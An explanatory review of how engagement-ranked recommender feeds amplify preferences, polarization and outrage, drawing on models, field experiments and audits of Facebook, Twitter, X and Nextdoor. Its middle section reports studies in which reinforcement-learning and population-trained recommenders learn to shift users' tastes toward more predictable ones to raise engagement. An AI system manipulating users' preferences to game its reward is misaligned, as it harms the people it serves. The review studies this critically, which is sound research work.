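Real recommenders rely on clicks on one item to predict whether a user will like similar items, but Jiang and colleagues' model leaves this out. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues made this criticism in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) and analysed a recommender based on matrix factorization. The recommender calculates a score, s, for each item as the dot product of the item's features and the user's weights on them, then converts s into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. It shows items with higher scores more often.

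Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users drift slightly beyond what the recommender predicts:

true probability − predicted probability = γ × α × r(s), where r(s) ≈ 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ measures how suggestible the user is, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift is strongest for users with moderate preferences and fades for those with strong ones. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the recommender predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the true chance is 83%. The recommender raises the score to match, but by then the user's preference has shifted further.

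The researchers proved that under mild conditions this process has only one resting point, where a user has no preferences, and that this point is unstable. For any other user, each update is expected to increase the overall size of the weights. In simulations where 0.1% to 1% of the items in a catalogue were problematic, the chance of recommending those items kept rising if a user had some initial affinity for them, however rare they were.

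Whether the loop settles depends largely on how users' interests are assumed to drift. If users are always a little keener than the recommender predicts, a recommender that keeps adjusting to them can never catch up. Under the different assumption in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), recommended content still attracts users' interests, but the combined system has a stationary point. The proof uses the Banach fixed-point theorem, which applies when each step shrinks distances by at least a fixed proportion. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for stable retraining rests on the same idea. Only measurements of real users could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

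Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They chose users for whom borderline nudity had made up, on average, over 25% of the videos they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these users, the researchers cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth. Another 37,000 served as a control group. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The feed had apparently been showing them so much of it that engagement suffered. The experiment didn't measure whether their tastes had drifted, so a recommender that misjudged fixed tastes could explain the result equally well.

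### Loops that run through other people

A loop can push people towards extreme content without changing anyone's tastes, because each person's ranking also depends on what other people did. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues studied this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), using lists of ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions between far left and far right. A participant clicks on one article and can then like or share it, which the researchers call highlighting. The probability that a participant clicks on an article depends on its place in the list and how well its political position matches their own.

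Each click adds 1 to the article's popularity, or 1 + η if the participant also highlights it. The ranking keeps separate popularity totals for left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants. A click counts in full towards the total for the participant's own group, and a fraction 1 − λ of it counts towards each of the other two. Everyone sees the same list if λ is 0, and each group sees a list based only on its own members' behaviour if λ is 1.

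In the first experiment, 432 people in the United States saw articles in random order. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%. People favoured articles that matched their own position, and centrists chose them about twice as often as they would have at random. About half of the participants at either extreme highlighted the articles they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

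In the second experiment, 1,534 people could change the rankings that later participants saw. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a shared ranking based only on clicks (λ = 0, η = 0) with a fully personalized one that strongly rewarded highlighting (λ = 1, η = 100). They ran each version three times on each of four topics, for 24 rankings with about 253 interactions each. With η at 100, a group whose members highlight half of their clicks adds an average of 51 points per click, while a group that highlights 35% adds 36, so people with extreme views have more influence on what their side sees.

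Under the second version, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrists' choices didn't change significantly. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 in the shared ranking, but fell to 3.9 in the personalized ranking for the left and 5.5 in the one for the right, where far-right articles rose to 3.2.

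The average clicked article was further from the centre on all four topics, though the difference for climate change wasn't statistically significant. The gap between what left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on widened for every topic except gender policies. These tests treat clicks, or blocks of clicks, as separate observations, and each condition had only three rankings, too few to compare whole rankings statistically. The experiment also changed personalization and the reward for highlighting at the same time, so only the simulations separate their effects. In the simulations, personalization had the stronger effect.

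This loop settles. In simulations based on the first experiment, both measures levelled off after 200 to 300 interactions, at a more partisan level than under the shared ranking. Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the change came from the rankings rather than from participants gradually changing their views.

### Drift as a side effect and as a strategy

A ranker trained to predict the next click may change users' tastes, but its training doesn't reward it for the later clicks those changes bring. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward, can do so over a long horizon. If the reward is engagement over many weeks, changing what a person likes in the first week can increase the reward from later weeks. Tastes that are easy to satisfy or predict bring more reward, so the system has an incentive to move people towards them.

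*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this incentive can affect systems that nobody designed to plan ahead. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a game in which it loses half a point by cooperating but gains a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it to care only about the current round, so it should never cooperate. Ordinary training produced this behaviour almost every time. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents now often learned to cooperate, because those that happened to cooperate were gaining the extra points when the procedure compared scores. A standard method called Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs even without population-based training.

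Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing a user an article always increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, systems trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate systems trained without it. A company may create a similar incentive if it tests several versions of a ranker on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the most engagement after a month. The researchers tried moving learners between environments so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

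In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward the predictable parts. The researchers scored the items users chose against their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

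| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would not originally have wanted. The short-sighted one shifted tastes in the same direction, but by less. Adding the other two scores to the training objective removed most of the harm but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which manipulating users increases engagement, and they acknowledge that this may not be true in real settings. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard Q-learning recommender also learned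 to shift simulated users' tastes, again on a much smaller scale than a real platform.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Outsiders can rarely test whether a commercial recommender has learned such a strategy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that nearly all popular platforms keep their systems secret, partly to prevent gaming, and that companies have little incentive to show that their own products manipulate people. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) proposes using public data to examine whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder for people to change their preferences over time, but such data contain only a biased fraction of what the recommender learns from.

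A later experiment comes closer to observing the loop in a live feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a week-long campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It stopped the boost for each user once one clip had appeared. About 18% of the 100,000 users in the boosted group saw a clip, compared with 2% of the 100,000 controls.

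The boosted group's late-night use rose by 14.75% that week. Eight weeks after the campaign, it was still 3.6% higher than the control group's. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. People's feeds also had more videos about games, anime and sport and fewer about books and cars. Livestream viewing, which the boost didn't cover, stayed the same.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated some users' appetite for celebrity-related entertainment and updated its estimate based on their reactions to the clips. If so, a deployed system changed its later recommendations because of behaviour that its own ranking had caused. The effect is surprisingly large for one clip among the roughly 400 videos the platform serves a typical user each day. It isn't clear that anyone's tastes changed, since the appetite may already have been there. Users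 watched a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, which could reflect better recommendations or a change in the users. Either way, the increase in late-night use shrank by about three quarters over the eight weeks, as one would expect if something was counteracting it.

### Why most users don't run away

The main objection to the runaway models is that hundreds of millions of people use engagement-ranked feeds every day, and most of them haven't become extreme. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts which blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Records of real users' behaviour suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. Unlike these automated accounts, a person who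 gets little out of extreme content can ignore it, and the recommender then learns to show less of it. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge that large field experiments with people's feeds have found limited short-run effects on attitudes.

*Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* argues that such loops usually reach an equilibrium, and compares them to a thermostat. Someone who likes sport is shown more of it until they tire of it and click on something else, and the recommender then shows them less. The effect of each additional post on a person's attitudes also tends to level off, while family, work and other media continue to influence them. The essay does mention disasters that researchers have linked to social media dynamics, though, including the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the attack on the United States Capitol.

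These brakes correspond to the pull k in the one-item model, and they make limitless growth implausible for most people. But if the pull is too weak, interest still ends up far from zero. The brakes also vary between people. In Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations, the same recommender moved the most suggestible users furthest, so a feed could leave the average person's tastes almost unchanged while pushing a small minority a long way.

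## Why does engagement favour outrage, and how much do feeds amplify it?

The models of drifting tastes apply equally well to chess videos and political arguments. If outrage produces more of the heavily weighted actions than other content does, a ranker like Phoenix will show more of it, even without being programmed to look for anger.

According to the Motivation–Attention–Design model, which *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarizes, people share moral and emotional posts to reinforce their group's identity, and such posts stand out and catch their attention. Likes and ranking algorithms strengthen both tendencies. An infuriating post also gives more people a reason to respond than a holiday photo does, because those who agree with it can share it and those who disagree can argue.

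*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) discusses a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg described a related pattern at Facebook. Wherever a platform draws the line between allowed and banned content, engagement with a post rises on average as the post gets closer to that line, even when people say afterwards that they disliked it. This is only indirect evidence about outrage, because borderline content can also be sexual, like the videos in Kalimeris and colleagues' experiment.

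### Moral language and hostility

William Brady and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017). They counted words that are both moral and emotional in 563,312 tweets about three divisive political issues, and found that each additional such word went with about 20% more retweets. If the effect compounds, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than one with none.

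Later work has found the same effect, but smaller. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on a new sample (n = 849,266) and found a 15% increase in shares per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations, and estimated an increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). At that rate, three words would increase shares by roughly 40%.

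These are correlations, and a shocking event might attract both moral language and attention. Brady and Van Bavel therefore ran five experiments with 2,498 people and found that moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more willing to share them. An intention to share in a survey is weaker evidence than a retweet, but the experiments show that the wording itself had an effect.

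The 2017 analysis also found that group membership limited this kind of spread. Mark Pack's *Messages that work for your own side don’t work for reaching others* states the practical lesson in its title. Moral language may help a post spread among people who already agree with it, which is different from provoking opponents into an argument.

Hostility toward the other political side also seems to attract engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier observational studies in which tweets expressing more of it tended to get more engagement, including one by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021). Other research found that people were more likely to share attacks on their opponents than praise for their own side.

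None of these counts isolates the effect of a ranking algorithm. As Milli and colleagues point out, emotional posts may get more engagement because people choose to follow accounts that feature them. The algorithm may also have ranked those posts higher, which would raise their counts even if readers didn't prefer them.

### Experiments that hid toxic posts

If hostile content increases engagement, removing it should reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube without the companies' involvement. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which recorded what each person saw for two weeks. The extension then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, and the researchers didn't tell the group when this started.

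"Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity overlaps with outrage, but a polite post about an injustice can make readers furious, and a post full of swearing can be friendly. The extension hid any text that its classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This hid 7% of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

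People in this group spent 1.3 minutes (9.2%) less per day on Facebook. They saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between users. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. But they spent 1.8 minutes more per day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so if only one platform cleans up its feed, it may lose some of its audience to competitors.

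The researchers then surveyed 4,120 other people to learn why toxicity has this effect. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, even though this took time and earned them nothing. The posts seem to have made them curious. To measure whether people minded the toxicity, the researchers asked how much payment they would want for reading similar posts later. There were signs that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. Profanity made no significant difference to the amount, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version. The survey therefore only tentatively supports the idea that toxicity attracts people against their own wishes. The May 2026 version of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' abstract no longer mentions welfare.

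Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect on use in two much larger trials, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. In 2022 the platform hid offensive comments after someone had reported them, which was often too late, so views of such comments fell by only 12%. In the next trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid the worst from the newsfeed, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. The researchers found no significant change in either trial in how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted, including how many offensive posts they wrote.

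The Nextdoor trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations, so they should have detected one as large as the browser experiment found. The results may differ because of differences between the platforms. Nextdoor members use real names and talk to people who live nearby, and in the first trial the control group saw only about two reported comments among roughly 360 in a month. The browser extension removed a much larger share of what people saw. Hostility probably keeps some people on some platforms for longer, but platforms don't generally need it to keep an audience.

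### When people act against their own preferences

A platform that sincerely wants to please its users can fail them by relying on their behaviour to infer what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps, which the host then refills. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away. Economists call the preferences that behaviour implies revealed preferences, and those that people express in words stated preferences.

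In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time and has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. The considered preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, the user impulsively carries on with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, the user decides whether to stay based on their considered preferences.

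Each item has an average value v to the user while they are still interested, and after each one there is a probability q that they remain interested. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. This gives:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the items they view purely on impulse after losing interest. Those items make the session longer but only waste the user's time. Users can foresee this, so they don't open the app if the expected net value is negative.

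Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its content more and more moreish:

| Probability of carrying on impulsively (p) | Expected items viewed | Expected net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Sessions could also reach 14 items if p stayed at zero and the content held the user's interest for longer. Their net value would then be 7 instead of 1, but the platform couldn't tell the two cases apart.

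Moreish content can benefit the user in this model. If content that appeals to impulse is also somewhat more valuable, so that v rises by 0.4 × p, the net value first increases from 5 to a peak of 6, when p is 0.5 and sessions average 11 items. Sessions are longest, at nearly 19 items, when p is about 0.9, so a feed that maximizes engagement goes past that peak to a point where the net value is zero.

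The model has no term for anger, and a run of comedy clips could be just as moreish as a run of political arguments. It also assumes that the appeal of one item doesn't depend on the items before it, and that users can predict how much they will get from a visit. It does establish that more engagement can mean less value even if the platform doesn't want to exploit anyone.

Some evidence suggests that people have conflicting preferences of this kind. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to give in to the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim,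 Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) screened Americans aged 18 to 24 for a small interview study. They report that 34 of the 38 who passed the initial checks showed a gap between the news they said they preferred and the news they engaged with.

What people say they want can be misleading. Someone may tell a researcher they want balanced reporting because it sounds respectable, which is why economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more. But if stated preferences matched behaviour, an engagement-ranked feed should also be the feed people say they want.

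### Twitter's ranked feed in 2023

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions the author had expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

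The comparison measures amplification, which is how much more of a certain kind of content a ranker shows than a baseline does, in this case the chronological feed. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user chose to follow, so a preference for following angry people can't by itself explain any extra anger in the ranked feed. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

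| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile for anger, and 0.75 would move it to the 77th. The ranked feed increased readers' own anger less than it increased the anger expressed in the tweets, perhaps because people can enjoy anger from their own side. Partisanship and hostility toward political opponents were also each 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed.

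Besides feeling angrier, readers felt slightly happier, sadder and more anxious after tweets from the ranked feed, so the ranker seems to have favoured emotional content in general. Among political tweets, though, anger increased far more than any other emotion.

Overall, users liked the ranked feed slightly more than the chronological one, but they were less likely to say they wanted the political tweets it chose. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. These results fit the idea that political content appeals to impulses people don't endorse, although the audit didn't measure those impulses directly.

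The participants were paid online workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling through a feed. Their own politics may have affected how angry they thought a tweet's author was, but the results were qualitatively similar when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets. The chronological baseline is a more awkward problem because earlier recommendations probably influenced which accounts people followed, so that feed may already have contained some of the ranker's effects. If so, the comparison would understate the ranker's total influence.

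### Stated values and replies on X

*Engagement, user satisfaction* doesn't identify which kind of engagement favoured the angry tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this question on X in September and October 2024, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about 19 personal values from a standard list, including caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected posts from each person's ranked feed and from the accounts they followed, and a language model rated which values each post expressed.

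The researchers then estimated which of the 19 values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. For each user, they compared the resulting order of values with the user's own, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. But the values the ranker amplified had a correlation of −0.150 with users' own. The mismatch was much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans. To find out why, the researchers recorded what people liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours.

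| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that went against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of these interactions, but they can still have a large influence on the feed because the ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023 valued a predicted reply at 13.5, compared with 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If the ranker's predictions matched these frequencies, replies would account for between about half of the total weight (if all the other interactions were reposts) and about two thirds (if they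 were all likes).

Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, the ranker learns that they reply to such posts, and it shows them more. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people sometimes engage because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, but platforms treat both as signs that they want more. In comments reported by 404 Media, X's former head of product later gave a similar account, calling the reply predictor the largest cause of ragebait.

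The study is observational, though, and the reply mechanism is its least certain part. The engagement data contain 961 interactions from 149 people, so 6.8% is only about 65 replies. The researchers didn't change anyone's replies or weights to see how the feed would change, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

The gap between the parties could also arise if the ranker favoured conservative content for any reason, because Democrats would then get a poorer match whatever they replied to. The ranker did amplify posts expressing tradition, conformity and security, and it demoted posts about caring and protecting nature. Epstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such a tilt, including *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment that also found effects on political opinions. Posts that were popular across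 the platform also tended to match Republicans' values better, which would affect the ranker's training data even if Democrats never argued with anyone.

A second study by the same team again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). The difference between the parties therefore seems fairly solid, but the claim that X works against everyone's values doesn't. Stanford HAI's article overstates the findings by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the interactions, both showed the opposite. The study also didn't measure anger. A post can conflict with someone's values without making them angry, and a post that fits their values can be an attack on the other side.

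### Misinformation and the limits of blaming replies

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, found that giving replies less weight might not curb misinformation. They compared 3,116 tweets about the 2024 US election that linked to unreliable websites with 6,853 that linked to reliable ones and had received the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on the unreliable tweets, compared with 46.4% on the reliable ones. Retweets accounted for most of the difference, averaging 3.7 per unreliable tweet and 3.2 per reliable one.

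Li and Gao then built a simulation of Twitter's 2023 ranker, trained and calibrated on the election tweets. Halving the reply weight shifted exposure slightly toward unreliable sources. Switching to X's August 2026 weights, which lower the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, made no significant difference. They attribute the problem to the ranker adding up its predictions, because enough predicted likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. When they reduced the scores of tweets with few predicted replies or quotes, unreliable tweets' share of exposure fell by up to about 8%.

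This is a simulation, not an audit of X's live feed, and its ranker never retrained on the behaviour it caused. The paper's title also overstates what its data show. On the real platform, tweets with unreliable links received on average only about a third as many views as tweets with reliable ones. Li and Gao claim only that unreliable tweets got more exposure than they would have under a rule that required replies or quotes.

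They describe replies as thoughtful because writing one takes effort. This seems to conflict with Epstein and colleagues' results, in which replies were the form of engagement that fitted people's values least. Both could be right, since someone can put a lot of effort into a furious answer. Outrage and misinformation also showed different patterns in Li and Gao's data. Angry or disgusted language was only slightly more common in tweets that relied on retweets, while the pattern for unreliable links was much stronger. Changing the reply weight could therefore reduce angry arguments with little effect on false stories.

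### How much comes from users' own choices

As Milli and colleagues recount, studies of YouTube have found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Many researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step toward political extremism. One of the studies, published by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues in 2023, concluded that subscriptions and outside links helped bring resentful users in particular to extremist channels. This fits the browsing records that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues discussed, and it suggests that much of the demand for extreme videos exists before the recommender does anything.

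These findings are limited because a subscription may have begun with a recommendation months earlier. Extreme channels are also only a small part of the question, since a feed can become angrier while showing only mainstream politics. On Twitter, the ranked feed showed people more anger than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed would have, so their choice of accounts can't explain all of the anger.

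A ranker can also amplify hostility for some users and reduce it for others. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which a platform replaced personalized posts with randomly chosen ones. Users in the control group saw an average of 19 toxic posts in a month. Some users' earlier engagement had led the algorithm to send them large amounts of toxic content, and random posts reduced their exposure. But those with the least previous exposure saw about 13 toxic posts instead of 10, because personalization had been keeping such posts out of their feeds.

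When feeds showed random posts instead of ranked ones, the average user shared 20% fewer toxic posts over the month, and the users most interested in toxic content shared 34% fewer. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see, which partly offset the reduction. The ranker had been showing more toxic posts to people who already wanted them, but those people went looking for something to share when they were shown fewer.

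### Which action the feed rewards

The earlier example of the holiday photo and the infuriating political post shows how much can depend on the weights. Leaving aside negative actions, the political post ranks higher whenever a reply is worth more than 3.2 likes. Twitter valued a reply at 27 likes in 2023, and X valued it at ten in August 2026. If replies and likes had equal weight, the photo would score about twice as high as the political post, with the same readers and predictions.

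People mostly repost what fits their values, and moral-emotional words increase sharing mainly within a political group. A feed that gave more weight to reposts and less to replies might therefore show fewer posts that offend the reader and more that attack the reader's opponents. This would improve the feed's score on Epstein and colleagues' measure, even if its posts were just as angry.

It is harder to predict whether ranking by viewing time favours outrage. People spent less time on Facebook when the browser extension hid toxic posts, so maximizing time there could favour keeping them. On Nextdoor, hiding offensive content didn't significantly change how often people visited or how much they read. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions get longer when content is moreish, meaning that it leaves people wanting more, and on a video platform that could as easily be comedy or celebrity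 gossip. After the bedtime campaign on the Chinese video platform, users' feeds shifted toward games, anime and sport. Ranking by viewing time might waste a lot of people's time without making them angry.

Ranking by what people say they want would reduce anger more directly, but it would also show them fewer posts from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, this selection had less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. There may have been few civil posts from opponents to replace the attacks, since there were only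 about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement ranker had picked half of them.

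## How do creators adapt to what the feed rewards?

A platform can retrain its ranker overnight, but creators take longer to change what they post. Dean and colleagues point out that a recommender influences what creators make and whether they take part at all. They also note that researchers have mostly modelled creators separately from viewers.

A feed can become angrier because people learn from likes and shares that their angry posts do better. It can also become angrier without anyone changing how they post, if creators who were always angry gain reach while calmer ones lose their audience and quit. The two processes mix because people also copy whoever is doing well. The difference matters for reversing the change, because people who learned to write angrily can learn something else when the reward changes, but creators who quit may not come back.

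### Learning from likes and shares

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this kind of learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were generally less political, had tweeted about United Airlines after staff forcibly removed a passenger from an overbooked plane.

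The researchers trained software to recognise outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. The software matched human labels 75% of the time. They compared how much outrage each person expressed on a given day with the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how their other tweets had done and how much outrage they had expressed over the past week.

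When feedback on outrage doubled, for example from five likes and shares per tweet to ten, people expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. If every doubling did the same, an increase from five to 80 would raise outrage by only about 8–13%. Recent feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, so many of them may have done most of their learning before the study began.

The same analysis of negative tweets in general found a weaker effect in the political group and no significant effect in the other, so people seem to learn outrage from feedback more readily than they learn general negativity. Because these findings are correlations, the researchers tested cause and effect in two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a network they had supposedly just joined. They then chose 30 times whether to share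 an outraged or a neutral political tweet, and could earn a bonus for collecting likes.

In one experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Among people whose feed had been calm, the odds of choosing an outraged tweet rose by about 10% with each choice. The odds rose by only 4% among people whose feed had been three quarters outrage, but this group had less left to learn. They had already picked up the local norm by reading their feed, and favoured outrage by about five to one on their first choice, before receiving any likes.

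In the other experiment, the people with a calm feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and gradually chose them more often, so likes can encourage restraint as well as anger. The experiments show that people can learn from likes in this way, but they probably exaggerate how much people normally do, because participants were told to work out what the network liked and had a financial incentive to get it right.

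A ranker can influence this learning because it determines how many people see a post and can like it. But Brady and colleagues didn't measure how much of the feedback came from ranking. Their result would also hold on a platform with a chronological feed if readers there liked outraged posts more than other posts.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (Formentin, 2025) analysed over 1.5 million tweets that members of parliament in Britain, Spain and Greece posted in 2021. Engagement with their positive and negative tweets predicted the tone of their later ones. Opposition members responded more to engagement with negative tweets, and members of the government to engagement with positive ones, which suggests that people can respond differently to the same feedback. Negative tone is also much broader than outrage.

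Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, studied 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. Upvotes on a hateful post predicted less hate in the person's next post, but more over the following week. One possible reason is that people often post again before they have seen their upvotes. Markowitz and Taylor also describe an earlier study of Gab, a similar network, which found no significant link between likes on hateful posts and the toxicity of what the same people wrote next. Another study, of 1.2 million tweets by US politicians, found that uncivil tweets got more likes and that politicians then became more uncivil. Social approval seems to reinforce hostility in some settings, but the strength and timing of the effect vary a lot.

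### Why expressed outrage can exceed felt outrage

People get likes for what they write, whether or not they feel it. Someone who is mildly annoyed may find that "this is a disgrace" gets more likes than "I disagree with this", and keep using the stronger phrase without becoming any angrier. The 2021 study raised this possibility but measured only the text of tweets.

In a later study, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about a contentious political subject and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and judged how outraged the writers had been. In three rounds, readers rated the writers' outrage about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the writers did, but readers didn't overestimate the writers'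 happiness.

This gap could arise because authors exaggerate their anger or because readers see more anger than is there. The study couldn't fully separate the two, but the evidence so far points more toward readers than authors. The more readers used social media to follow politics, the more they overestimated outrage. The feedback authors had received for past outrage didn't predict the gap, which counts against the idea that likes had taught them to exaggerate. Authors may also have understated their anger when a university research account asked about it.

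Readers' mistakes can still affect what people post. In one experiment, 600 people saw one of two feeds of tweets whose writers had reported feeling equally outraged. Earlier readers had greatly overestimated the writers' outrage in one feed and judged it fairly accurately in the other. People who saw the overestimated feed rated the network's collective outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. In another experiment, with 1,200 people, those who saw the overestimated tweets also thought it more acceptable to post new outraged tweets to that network. *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) found that some observations in the first three rounds had been accidentally duplicated, but reproduced the results after correcting this.

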